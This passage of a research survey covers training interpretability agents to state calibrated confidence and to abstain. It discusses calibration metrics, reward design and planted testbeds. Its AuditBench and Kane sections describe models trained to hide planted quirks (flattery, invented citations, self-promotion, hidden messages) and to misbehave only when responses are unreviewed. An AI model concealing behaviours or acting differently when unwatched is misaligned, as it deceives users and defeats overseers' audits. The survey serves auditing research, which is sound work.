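# Training interpretability agents to abstain and to report how well evidence supports their claims

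## What interpretability agents claim, and what a calibrated report would be

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design a language model's training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Researchers have traced some of these computations by hand, which is slow, and have recently started using other language models to do it. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that investigates a second model, the *target model*, and explains it in words.

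These explanations are often wrong, and it is hard to tell from their wording. An agent might write "this component detects the letter x" after a decisive experiment or as a guess. One possible remedy is to use reinforcement learning to train the agent to give each claim a probability that matches how often such claims are true, and to decline to make claims it cannot support. Researchers have tried this kind of training on question answering, mathematics and tool use. No published experiment appears to have tried it on an interpretability agent, so the evidence for judging the idea has to come from those other tasks.

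### Activations, components and interventions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains two kinds of *component*. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The activation at a given layer is therefore the original input plus everything the components have added so far,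 which lets a researcher isolate and alter one component's contribution. A group of components that together produce some behaviour is a *circuit*.

Tampering matters because watching is not enough. An MLP may respond strongly to the letter x even though the rest of the model makes no use of the response. A *causal intervention* changes something inside the model and measures what happens to the output. In activation patching, a common kind, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the computation carry on. If $M$ is some measure of the output, the effect of the patch is

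$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{first}}}{M_{\text{second}} - M_{\text{first}}}.$$

A value near 0 means the patch did almost nothing. A value near 1 means that copying this one component made the model behave almost as if it had received the second input. (The ratio can also land outside that range, which complicates its reading.)

### A tool-using agent

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE that runs Python code on a target model. They tested it on 84 small transformers whose mechanisms they already knew. One transformer computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent receives a few such examples and a list of the components that matter, here the MLP in layer 0 and one attention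 head in layer 1, and has to work out what each component does.

In the run on the MLP, the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying language model. It recorded the MLP's output for four letters. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 from one another, so the agent hypothesised that the MLP is a yes-or-no detector for x. It then patched the MLP's output for another letter into a position holding an x, and did the reverse. The measured effects were about 0.97 and 0.99. The agent recorded that the evidence supported the hypothesis, chose the label "indicator" from a list of five roles, and described the component in a sentence that closely matches the known answer.

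That was a good run, but across four underlying models HyVE chose the right label for 67% to 79% of components, and its written descriptions scored between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each experiment, the agent must answer "support" or "refute", and it is instructed to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous. If three hypotheses in a row fail to gain support, the system keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. But the prompts for the final stages describe every hypothesis as validated, require exactly one label per component, and have no field for confidence. As a result, a hypothesis backed by an effect of 0.97 and a last guess that no experiment supported can both be reported as one label and one sentence.

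Longer reports have a further difficulty, because they bundle many statements together. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, set an agent to study one attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The head helps the model to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The agent wrote down five hypotheses, tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and then delivered a final report. Among its statements were these:

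- At the last word, the head reads mainly from the name of the person who is not acting, usually with a weight of 0.7 to 0.95 out of 1.
- Removing the head's contribution lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16.
- The head carries information about position and structure, not about which name it is.
- It fails for companies and other non-human entities.
- Its specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", since human interactions follow reciprocal patterns.

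The first two statements are measurements. The statement about position is hard to reconcile with another result in the same report, in which the head's output, read as a prediction of the next word, gave the right name a probability near 1. Human researchers had earlier described this head as copying the name forward. No patching experiment could test the remark about evolution. All five statements are worded with the same confidence. Haklay and colleagues also found that the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite this circuit from memory, so even a correct statement here may depend little on the experiments.

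### An activation oracle

The other kind of agent runs no experiments. An *activation oracle* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to take a target model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model. They write a prompt made up of a layer number, some placeholder tokens, and a question in ordinary English. While the oracle processes this prompt, they add one activation vector from the target model at each placeholder. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector from the target, the new activation is

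$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the target's vector and discards its length. The factor in front rescales the result to the size of the existing activation, so vectors from different layers all have comparable strength.

An untrained copy can interpret little of such input, so the oracle needs training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the position the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The remaining 64,000 were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate.

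They then tried the oracle on target models with a secret word. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned 20 models, each with its own word, to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a word without using it. In the paper's opening illustration, the word is "tree". The researchers prompt the Taboo model to reveal the word, and it outputs a refusal. They insert its activations from that exchange into the oracle's prompt and ask, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle outputs "tree", although the word appears nowhere in the text and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

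On this task the oracle named the right word 21% of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals. This was a clear advance, but about four in five of the oracle's answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers even when its confidence is low.

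Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the project, also warns that the oracle may make its own inferences. A target model might represent several traits of a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle that reads those traits could make that inference itself and attribute it to the target. Its claim about the target would then be false, even if the user is Irish.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

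A *claim* is one checkable statement within an explanation, such as "this MLP detects the letter x". The agent writes a *stated confidence* next to each claim, which is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. An agent has good *calibration* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. It has good *discrimination* when it gives true claims higher confidence than false ones. An agent can have either property without the other.

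As an example of how to measure them, suppose an agent makes ten claims about the transformer that computes the running fraction of x. The claims and confidences below are invented, but the transformer's known mechanism determines which claims are right. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
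|---|---|---|---|
| The MLP detects whether the current token is x | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| The MLP treats a, b and c almost alike | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| The head averages over the positions so far | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| The head uses the MLP's signal | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| The MLP also counts earlier x tokens | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| The model outputs the fraction of x so far | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
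| Later tokens do not affect the head | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| The head compares each token with the one before | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| Tokens other than x do not affect the fraction | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| The head copies a single earlier token | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 |

*Expected calibration error* compares confidence with accuracy in groups. It sorts $N$ claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's size $n_b$:

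$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert .$$

Here the five claims at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1. The four claims at 0.6 are right 50% of the time, also a gap of 0.1. The single claim at 0.2 is wrong, a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an error of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11.

The last group shows a weakness of this measure. One claim is either right or wrong, so a group of one claim at 0.2 can never have a gap below 0.2, however honest the agent. A single report contains far too few claims to judge calibration. The test needs hundreds of claims from many reports. (The benchmark that HyVE ran on has 163 labelled components.)

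The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average of the squared errors, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in claim $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 or 0. The last column of the table adds up to 1.93, so the score is 0.193. Nearly half of it comes from one line, the false claim that the agent gave 90%.

The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong claims make 24 pairs. The right claim has higher confidence in 14 of them and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75. Pure chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature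 Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use a "Surprisal AUROC" that rescales the difference between two average ratings and does not compare pairs. Their formula would give about 0.61 for this table.

Suppose a second agent makes the same ten claims. Its claims are right 60% of the time on average, so it assigns each one a confidence of 0.6 without assessing them individually.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
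|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.11 | 0.193 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |

This agent is perfectly calibrated, because all ten claims fall into one group with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6. But every pair of claims is tied, so its confidence scores don't discriminate between correct and incorrect claims and can't help a reader decide which ones to trust. Comparing the two agents by calibration error alone would still favor this one.

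The Brier score ranks them the other way, and simple algebra shows why. When all claims in a group share the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{accuracy}_b(1 - \text{accuracy}_b).$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small only when the agent has sorted its claims well, so that the claims in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The first agent scores 0.013 + 0.180 and the lazy one 0 + 0.240. Most of the first agent's loss comes from imperfect sorting, and relabelling its confidence levels would not reduce that part.

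Discrimination also makes *abstention*, or declining to make a claim, useful. If the first agent dropped every claim below 0.5, six of its remaining nine would be right. If it kept only the claims at 0.9, four out of five would be right. The lazy agent can't improve its accuracy this way, because any cut-off keeps all ten of its claims or none.

Some existing agents have a fixed rule that comes close to abstention. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system explains *features*, which are recurring patterns that a separate method extracts from a model's activations. For one feature, the first label was about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests showed that it had missed the main trigger, informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" were still closely matched after every test, so the system flagged the feature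 as having no single meaning and reported the competing readings. The system raises this flag based on thresholds set by its designers and did not learn when to raise it.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and updating its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a question. An oracle's answer is a sentence or two, while a tool-using agent's answer is its whole run, including the experiments and the final report. Training samples answers from the policy, and a *grader* (a program or another model) gives each one a numerical score, the *reward*.

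A score means little without something to compare it with, since some questions are much easier than others. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, makes the comparison within a single question. It samples a group of answers to that question and gives each an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Answers that beat their group's average become more probable and the others less so. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

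The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the agent makes four runs on the same component. One explanation is right, two are wrong, and in the fourth run the agent reports that the evidence does not settle the matter. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right explanation gets an advantage of +1.73. The two wrong explanations and the abstention each get −0.58, so training discourages the honest abstention as strongly as it discourages each wrong explanation.

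Abstaining can never beat a group's average, because it earns 0, the lowest possible reward. Its advantage is negative when at least one guess in the group is right and zero when none is. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, which is never less than the 0 earned by abstaining. At the accuracy above, an oracle that always names a word in the Taboo game would earn an average of 0.21 per question. If it learned to abstain when unsure, it could earn no more than that, and it would lose reward each time it abstained where its guess would have been right.

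This reward does not depend on the agent's stated confidence either. A right answer earns 1 whether the agent states 55% or 99% confidence, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not the agent hedged. The agent therefore has no incentive from this reward to match its stated confidence to how often it is right.

Neither HyVE nor the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were trained this way. HyVE prompts general-purpose models, and the oracles learned from examples with fixed answers, though Karvonen and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a possible next step. The obvious reward for that step would favour confident guessing. It is unclear whether another reward could make an agent's report match its evidence, so that a claim resting on a patching effect of 0.97 reads differently from a last guess, and a component that the experiments did not explain is reported as unexplained. The Brier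 score is a natural candidate, since it depends on the stated confidence and penalises confident errors most. It may not be enough, because an agent that recalls a published circuit can be confident and right while its own experiments add almost nothing. Any such reward also requires judging whether each claim is right, which nobody can yet do for most components of most models.

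## Planted testbeds: where right and wrong labels come from

To get claims marked right or wrong, researchers make targets whose answer they already know. They write a function, compile a program into a network, or fine-tune a model to behave oddly, and then hand the result to an agent that has not seen the answer. A target of this kind is a *planted testbed*. (Whether planted targets resemble natural ones is a separate problem.)

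### Functions written in code

Functions are the easiest thing to plant. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 "synthetic neural modules" that imitate parts of a language model. A numeric function might be a straight line with added noise, and a string function might reverse a word and then replace one letter. Each neural module is a language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept such as road transport, or to apply a rule such as "country to capital, except in Asia".

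The agent has only black-box access. It calls the function on inputs of its choice, reads the outputs, and writes a description, along with Python code if the function works on numbers or strings. For a numeric function $f$ and the agent's version $g$, the answer counts as right if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]} < 0.1$$

for inputs between −128 and 128. For string functions, the test compares the outputs of the agent's code with the true outputs on ten inputs and accepts only exact matches. Descriptions in words go to a second language model, which receives the description and three input–output pairs and has to pick the one pair that comes from the function. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

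GPT-4, the strongest model in these 2023 tests, succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions when it chose all its own inputs. Some weaker models invented outputs without running the function. A calibration reward should discourage this kind of unsupported claim.

FIND's generator can produce a practically unlimited number of numeric and string functions, though many differ only in their constants. The concept modules draw on just 140 concepts. Because the agent never sees activations, FIND can train it to experiment on functions and describe them, but not to read a model's internals.

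### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Each step that works on one position at a time becomes an MLP, and each step that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. The main example computes the running fraction of x, the same function as in the HyVE run. The architecture always begins with attention and ends with an MLP, so besides the two components the program uses, the compiled model has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing.

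An agent can inspect everything in such a network, and the program supplies the answer for every component. Compilation usually takes less than a second. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. There are fewer distinct functions than programs, because in a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs.

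Compiled networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain known circuits. They assign each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they run the program on one input but replace a step's value with the value it takes on another input. They make the same replacement in the assigned component and penalise any difference between the program's output and the network's.

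This alone is not enough, because components with no assigned step can still contribute to the computation. The researchers also patch these components and penalise the network if its output departs from the correct answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both tests succeeded on every validation example.

The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. The labels record which components and connections belong to the circuit. They do not include graded written descriptions, so a researcher who wants to train an agent on written claims has to derive those descriptions from the program. The networks are also slower to produce, since each took roughly one to eight hours to train on one GPU.

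### Models that hide a word

The Taboo models used to test activation oracles come from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 20 words from a list of 1,000 common English nouns and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B for each word. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The word never appears in the conversations, so the fine-tuned model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

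An oracle sees only such a model's activations, while a tool-using agent can also talk to it. The correct answer is a single word, but measured accuracy depends heavily on how many guesses count. Cywiński and colleagues tested the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's activations into predictions of the next word. Its top guess was right on 16.5% of prompts, and the word was among its top five guesses on 35%. For 75% of the models, the word was in the top five on at least one of ten prompts.

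The list of nouns limits this testbed to about a thousand answers, and each answer needs its own fine-tuned model. More prompts on the same 20 models would give more training examples but no new answers. An agent could learn the 20 words and guess among them, so a fair test would have to use words that never appeared in its training.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on models that conceal the user's gender. A random guess is right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the oracle read anything from the activations.

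### Models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the testbed closest to a real safety audit, plants tendencies rather than facts. Its 14 behaviours, planted in Llama 3.3 70B, include flattery, invented citations, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic.

Each behaviour was planted in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it, such as reports of fictional evaluations.

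Many of the resulting models disclosed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. One method was supervised fine-tuning on responses that reveal nothing. The other, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also penalises responses that disclose the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two hiding methods gives 56 models.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target. Some runs add another tool:

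- *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its response with chosen words.
- *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and has it continue a piece of text.
- *White-box tools* read or alter its activations. They include activation oracles, the logit lens and *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations.

In the "scaffolded" versions of the first three tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the target's outputs at once. After 25,000 tokens of investigation, the agent narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

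| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the target was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On that harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and lowered it by more than three points on both KTO groups.

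Activation oracles worked well in some cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 when it also had oracle output. But the agent did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. Petri's summaries of one target directly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent misread this as sycophancy. Steering targets towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

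This range of difficulty helps with calibration training, because an agent must see both strong and weak cases to learn to tell them apart. But an agent that learned to recognise document-trained models could take a shortcut and raise its confidence on all of them without weighing the evidence for any particular behaviour.

The grading would also need to change. One match in a list of ten predictions counts as a success, and the other nine carry no penalty. If every list had ten predictions and each successful list had one match, fewer than 4% of the chat-only agent's predictions would be right. The agent's instructions require it to record its confidence and remaining uncertainty for each candidate, but the grader's instructions don't mention confidence. A calibration reward would have to score each prediction separately. With only 14 behaviours, researchers would have to keep whole behaviours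 out of training to test whether the agent had learned more than the list of behaviours.

### When the planted label is wrong

Planting a behaviour does not guarantee that the target has it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ran into this while testing an auditing method. They train a small random share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and check whether it picks the behaviour up more readily than a comparison model does. To test this they needed models that really had the behaviours, so they screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using two criteria that they had registered in advance:

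- On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it more than 50% of the time.
- It must show the behaviour clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates must lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

A model that shows the planted behaviour on only a third of the relevant prompts fails the first criterion, even if it behaves differently from the original model. The second criterion is meant to exclude behaviours that the original already has. For example, if a "flattery" model flatters on 70% of prompts and the original on 60%, the behaviour is common, but planting it has changed little.

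Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were flattery, deferring to users, self-promotion, the preference for Russian interests, reward functions that an AI could exploit, and hidden messages in synthetic data. Several of these are subtle by design, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, though their test was less demanding and their base model was larger. The failures therefore don't show that these behaviours are absent or that about half of AuditBench's labels are wrong, but they do suggest that an agent could investigate some of these models competently, find little, and lose marks for reporting that accurately.

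The grader can also mark a correct report wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. If an agent discovers and reports one of these, the grader would mark the report wrong because it compares reports only with the planted behaviour.

Simpler testbeds have similar problems. Vicuna gave words related to a FIND concept an average score of 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08. But for the concept "hiking", related words averaged only 0.38, and for "the relationship of an element to its class", unrelated words averaged 0.71. An accurate description of either module would not match its planted concept well.

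In InterpBench, components outside the circuit have almost no effect when researchers patch in activations from another input, but some do when they replace the components' output with zeros. Gupta and colleagues note that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. An agent that used zeroing could report a real effect that contradicts the label.

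Such errors limit what calibration training can achieve, because the agent can only learn to match the labels. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped at random, a claim whose true probability is $p$ gets marked right with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e .$$

With 10% of labels flipped, claims that are true 95% of the time get marked right only 86% of the time, and the reward teaches the agent to write 86%. Real errors are probably worse than random ones, because they cluster in particular behaviours. (Graders add mistakes of their own.)

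### Targets with nothing to find

AuditBench is also limited as a training set because the agent is told that every target has a planted quirk and told to keep searching. This is sensible for comparing tools, but an agent trained only under these conditions would never see a case where "I found nothing" was the correct report.

The effect on confidence follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of training targets that have something planted, and let $L$ be how many times more probable the agent's evidence is when something is there than when nothing is. The probability that something is there is then

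$$\frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)} .$$

If every target has a planted behaviour, then $\pi = 1$ and the formula gives 1 regardless of the evidence, so the best policy is to state 100% confidence that the target hides something. An agent that did the same with an ordinary model would report hidden behaviours that do not exist.

*Null cases* are targets, or parts of targets, where there is nothing to find or where the evidence cannot settle the question. FIND includes some of the first kind. About 15% of its numeric functions have a corrupted interval, where random values replace the normal output, and the agent is told only that there may be one. Suppose every such interval covers 10 units of the 256-unit range, and the agent tests 20 random points and notices nothing odd. It would miss an interval about 45% of the time, so $L$ is 0.45, and the probability of a corrupted interval falls from 15%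 to about 7%. A calibrated agent would report "no corrupted interval" with about 93% confidence, and more tests that found nothing would justify higher confidence.

Kane and colleagues provide both kinds. In work separate from AuditBench, they trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) indicates that nobody reviews the responses. One of these models leaves out obvious safety warnings. They also trained a control for each model. The controls see the same system prompts and always behave well. They tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal the behaviour, with 100 responses per attempt. The planted models and their controls revealed it at indistinguishable rates.

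An agent limited to those ten attempts has an $L$ of about 1. If half its targets are controls, it should report 50% for every target or abstain. Training part of the parameters did separate the pairs, so whether the evidence suffices depends on the agent's tools as well as on the target. Training could therefore give the agent the same target with different tools and reward it for changing its confidence accordingly.

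| Testbed | Distinct planted answers | Null cases |
|---|---|---|
| FIND | 2,275 functions, plus a generator | Functions without a corrupted interval |
| Tracr | About 533,000 programs in one dataset, many equivalent | Layers that do nothing |
| InterpBench | 86 networks | Components outside the circuit |
| Secret-word models | 20 words | None |
| AuditBench | 14 behaviours | None |
| Models by Kane and colleagues | 5 behaviours | A matched control for each |

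Researchers could add unmodified models to the secret-word set and to AuditBench. This is easy for secret words, since ordinary Gemma has no word to hide. It is harder for AuditBench because an unmodified Llama still has its own quirks, so "no planted behaviour" does not mean "no unusual behaviour".

### Partly correct explanations

Many explanations are only partly right. In one FIND run, the planted concept was road transport. GPT-4 found high scores for car and bus and scores near zero for boat and airplane, and concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". But train scored only 0.13, so the description is slightly too broad. A strict right-or-wrong label would treat it the same as "the function responds to animals", even though it is far more accurate.

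A lenient rule can instead pass wrong answers. Another function in FIND drops from 9.7 to 0.7 in a narrow band around $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 measured 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, then wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. The formula for numeric functions gives GPT-4's code an error of about 0.04, well under the limit of 0.1, because the code matches the true function almost everywhere else. The answer passes even though its most informative claim contradicts GPT-4's own measurements.

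The choice of scoring rule can change the share of right answers several times over. GPT-4 scored 23% on FIND's string functions when its code had to match exactly and 82% when another model matched its descriptions to examples, though the second test is multiple choice, which accounts for some of the gap. The decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained reproduced the planted program exactly in 26% of cases, but 73% of its programs behaved identically to the planted one. In one case it wrote a different formula that gives the same result for every value that can occur there. Marking that formula wrong would be a labelling error if the claim is about behaviour, but arguably correct if the claim is about mechanism.

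*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows the same effect on 21 secret-word models. Its method groups similar activations and lists the words closest to each group. The method's success rate depends on what counts as a success. The hidden word came first on at least one group's list in 12 models (57%) and in the top four in 17 (81%). In 19 (90%), the top words were recognisably related to the hidden word.

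A stated confidence therefore means little unless the reader knows the marking rule. An agent trained to be calibrated under a lenient rule would be overconfident under a strict one, even if its explanations stayed the same. The rule also affects what the agent claims, because if vague answers pass, giving them is the easiest way to be both right and confident. For this reason, AuditBench's grader is instructed to reject vague or general observations, though it must still decide how specific an answer needs to be.

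Karvonen and colleagues gave partial credit when grading explanations of models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice. On their five-point scale, a score of 2 meant that the explanation identified the subject, such as risky finance. Most of these models showed no wider misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible.

Suppose a reward compares stated confidence with this score divided by five. Under squared error, the agent does best by stating its expected score divided by five. An agent certain that it has identified only the subject should state 0.4, and so should an agent with a 40% chance of being completely right and a 60% chance of being completely wrong. A reader would want to treat those two reports very differently.

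Grading smaller claims separately avoids some of this. The road transport answer could be split into three claims: the function responds to transport, it responds only to transport on land, and it responds to trains as strongly as to cars. The planted function determines whether each claim is true, and the agent could be confident about the first two while doubting the third.

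## Confidence and abstention without a calibration reward

Users can estimate how uncertain a language model's claim is without training the model further. They can tell it to admit uncertainty, ask it for a numerical confidence level, sample its answer many times and count how often it repeats itself, or fit a separate calibrator to its output. These methods use far fewer resources than reinforcement learning, so a calibration reward is only worth using if it works better than they do. Researchers have tested most of them on activation oracles, but the evidence for tool-using agents comes from question answering and similar tasks.

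### Asking the oracle to say "not sure"

The simplest method is to instruct the agent to say when it is not sure. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave oracles activations from Qwen3-32B as it reasoned through mathematics, logic and physics problems. Their questions had the form "Is the model uncertain about something? If yes, what? If no, say not sure". The oracles often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem. Across 77 probes, a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic.

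The specific answers were often wrong. One puzzle was about how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. When the researchers asked what alternatives the target was considering, the oracle answered with the number of eggs laid by two hens. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later workshop version, says that oracles "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific".

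This instruction is a poor test of abstention because it uses "not sure" to mean "no". An oracle that detects no uncertainty in the target has to give the same reply as one that cannot tell. In a more informative experiment, they wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. For example, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its area. They took 54 short passages from the target's solutions, such as "That means we only need to", that contain no hint of whether anything is missing. They then asked the oracle whether the target lacked information.

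| Source of the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the words from the complete case spliced in | 57% |

When the words were the same, the rise from 59% to 78% disappeared and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, so it was probably responding to the wording. It never named the missing fact. The activations for a few neutral words may not contain that information. If so, no oracle could have answered, but a calibrated one would have abstained. This one reported a gap in most of the cases where there was none.

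### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

General-purpose chat models, which tool-using agents are built on, respond better to such instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The researchers prompted the models to give an answer with a confidence score, announced a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and added five principles about honesty and evidence. The payoffs appear only in the prompt, and the models' weights don't change.

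A model can reduce its errors simply by refusing more often, so the researchers added a second stage. Whenever the model abstains, they make it guess anyway. This shows whether the abstention prevented an error or withheld a right answer. Their summary measure is

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right}),$$

which is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to whether it would have been right.

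| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told it may say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told it may say "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B, told it may say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
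| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |

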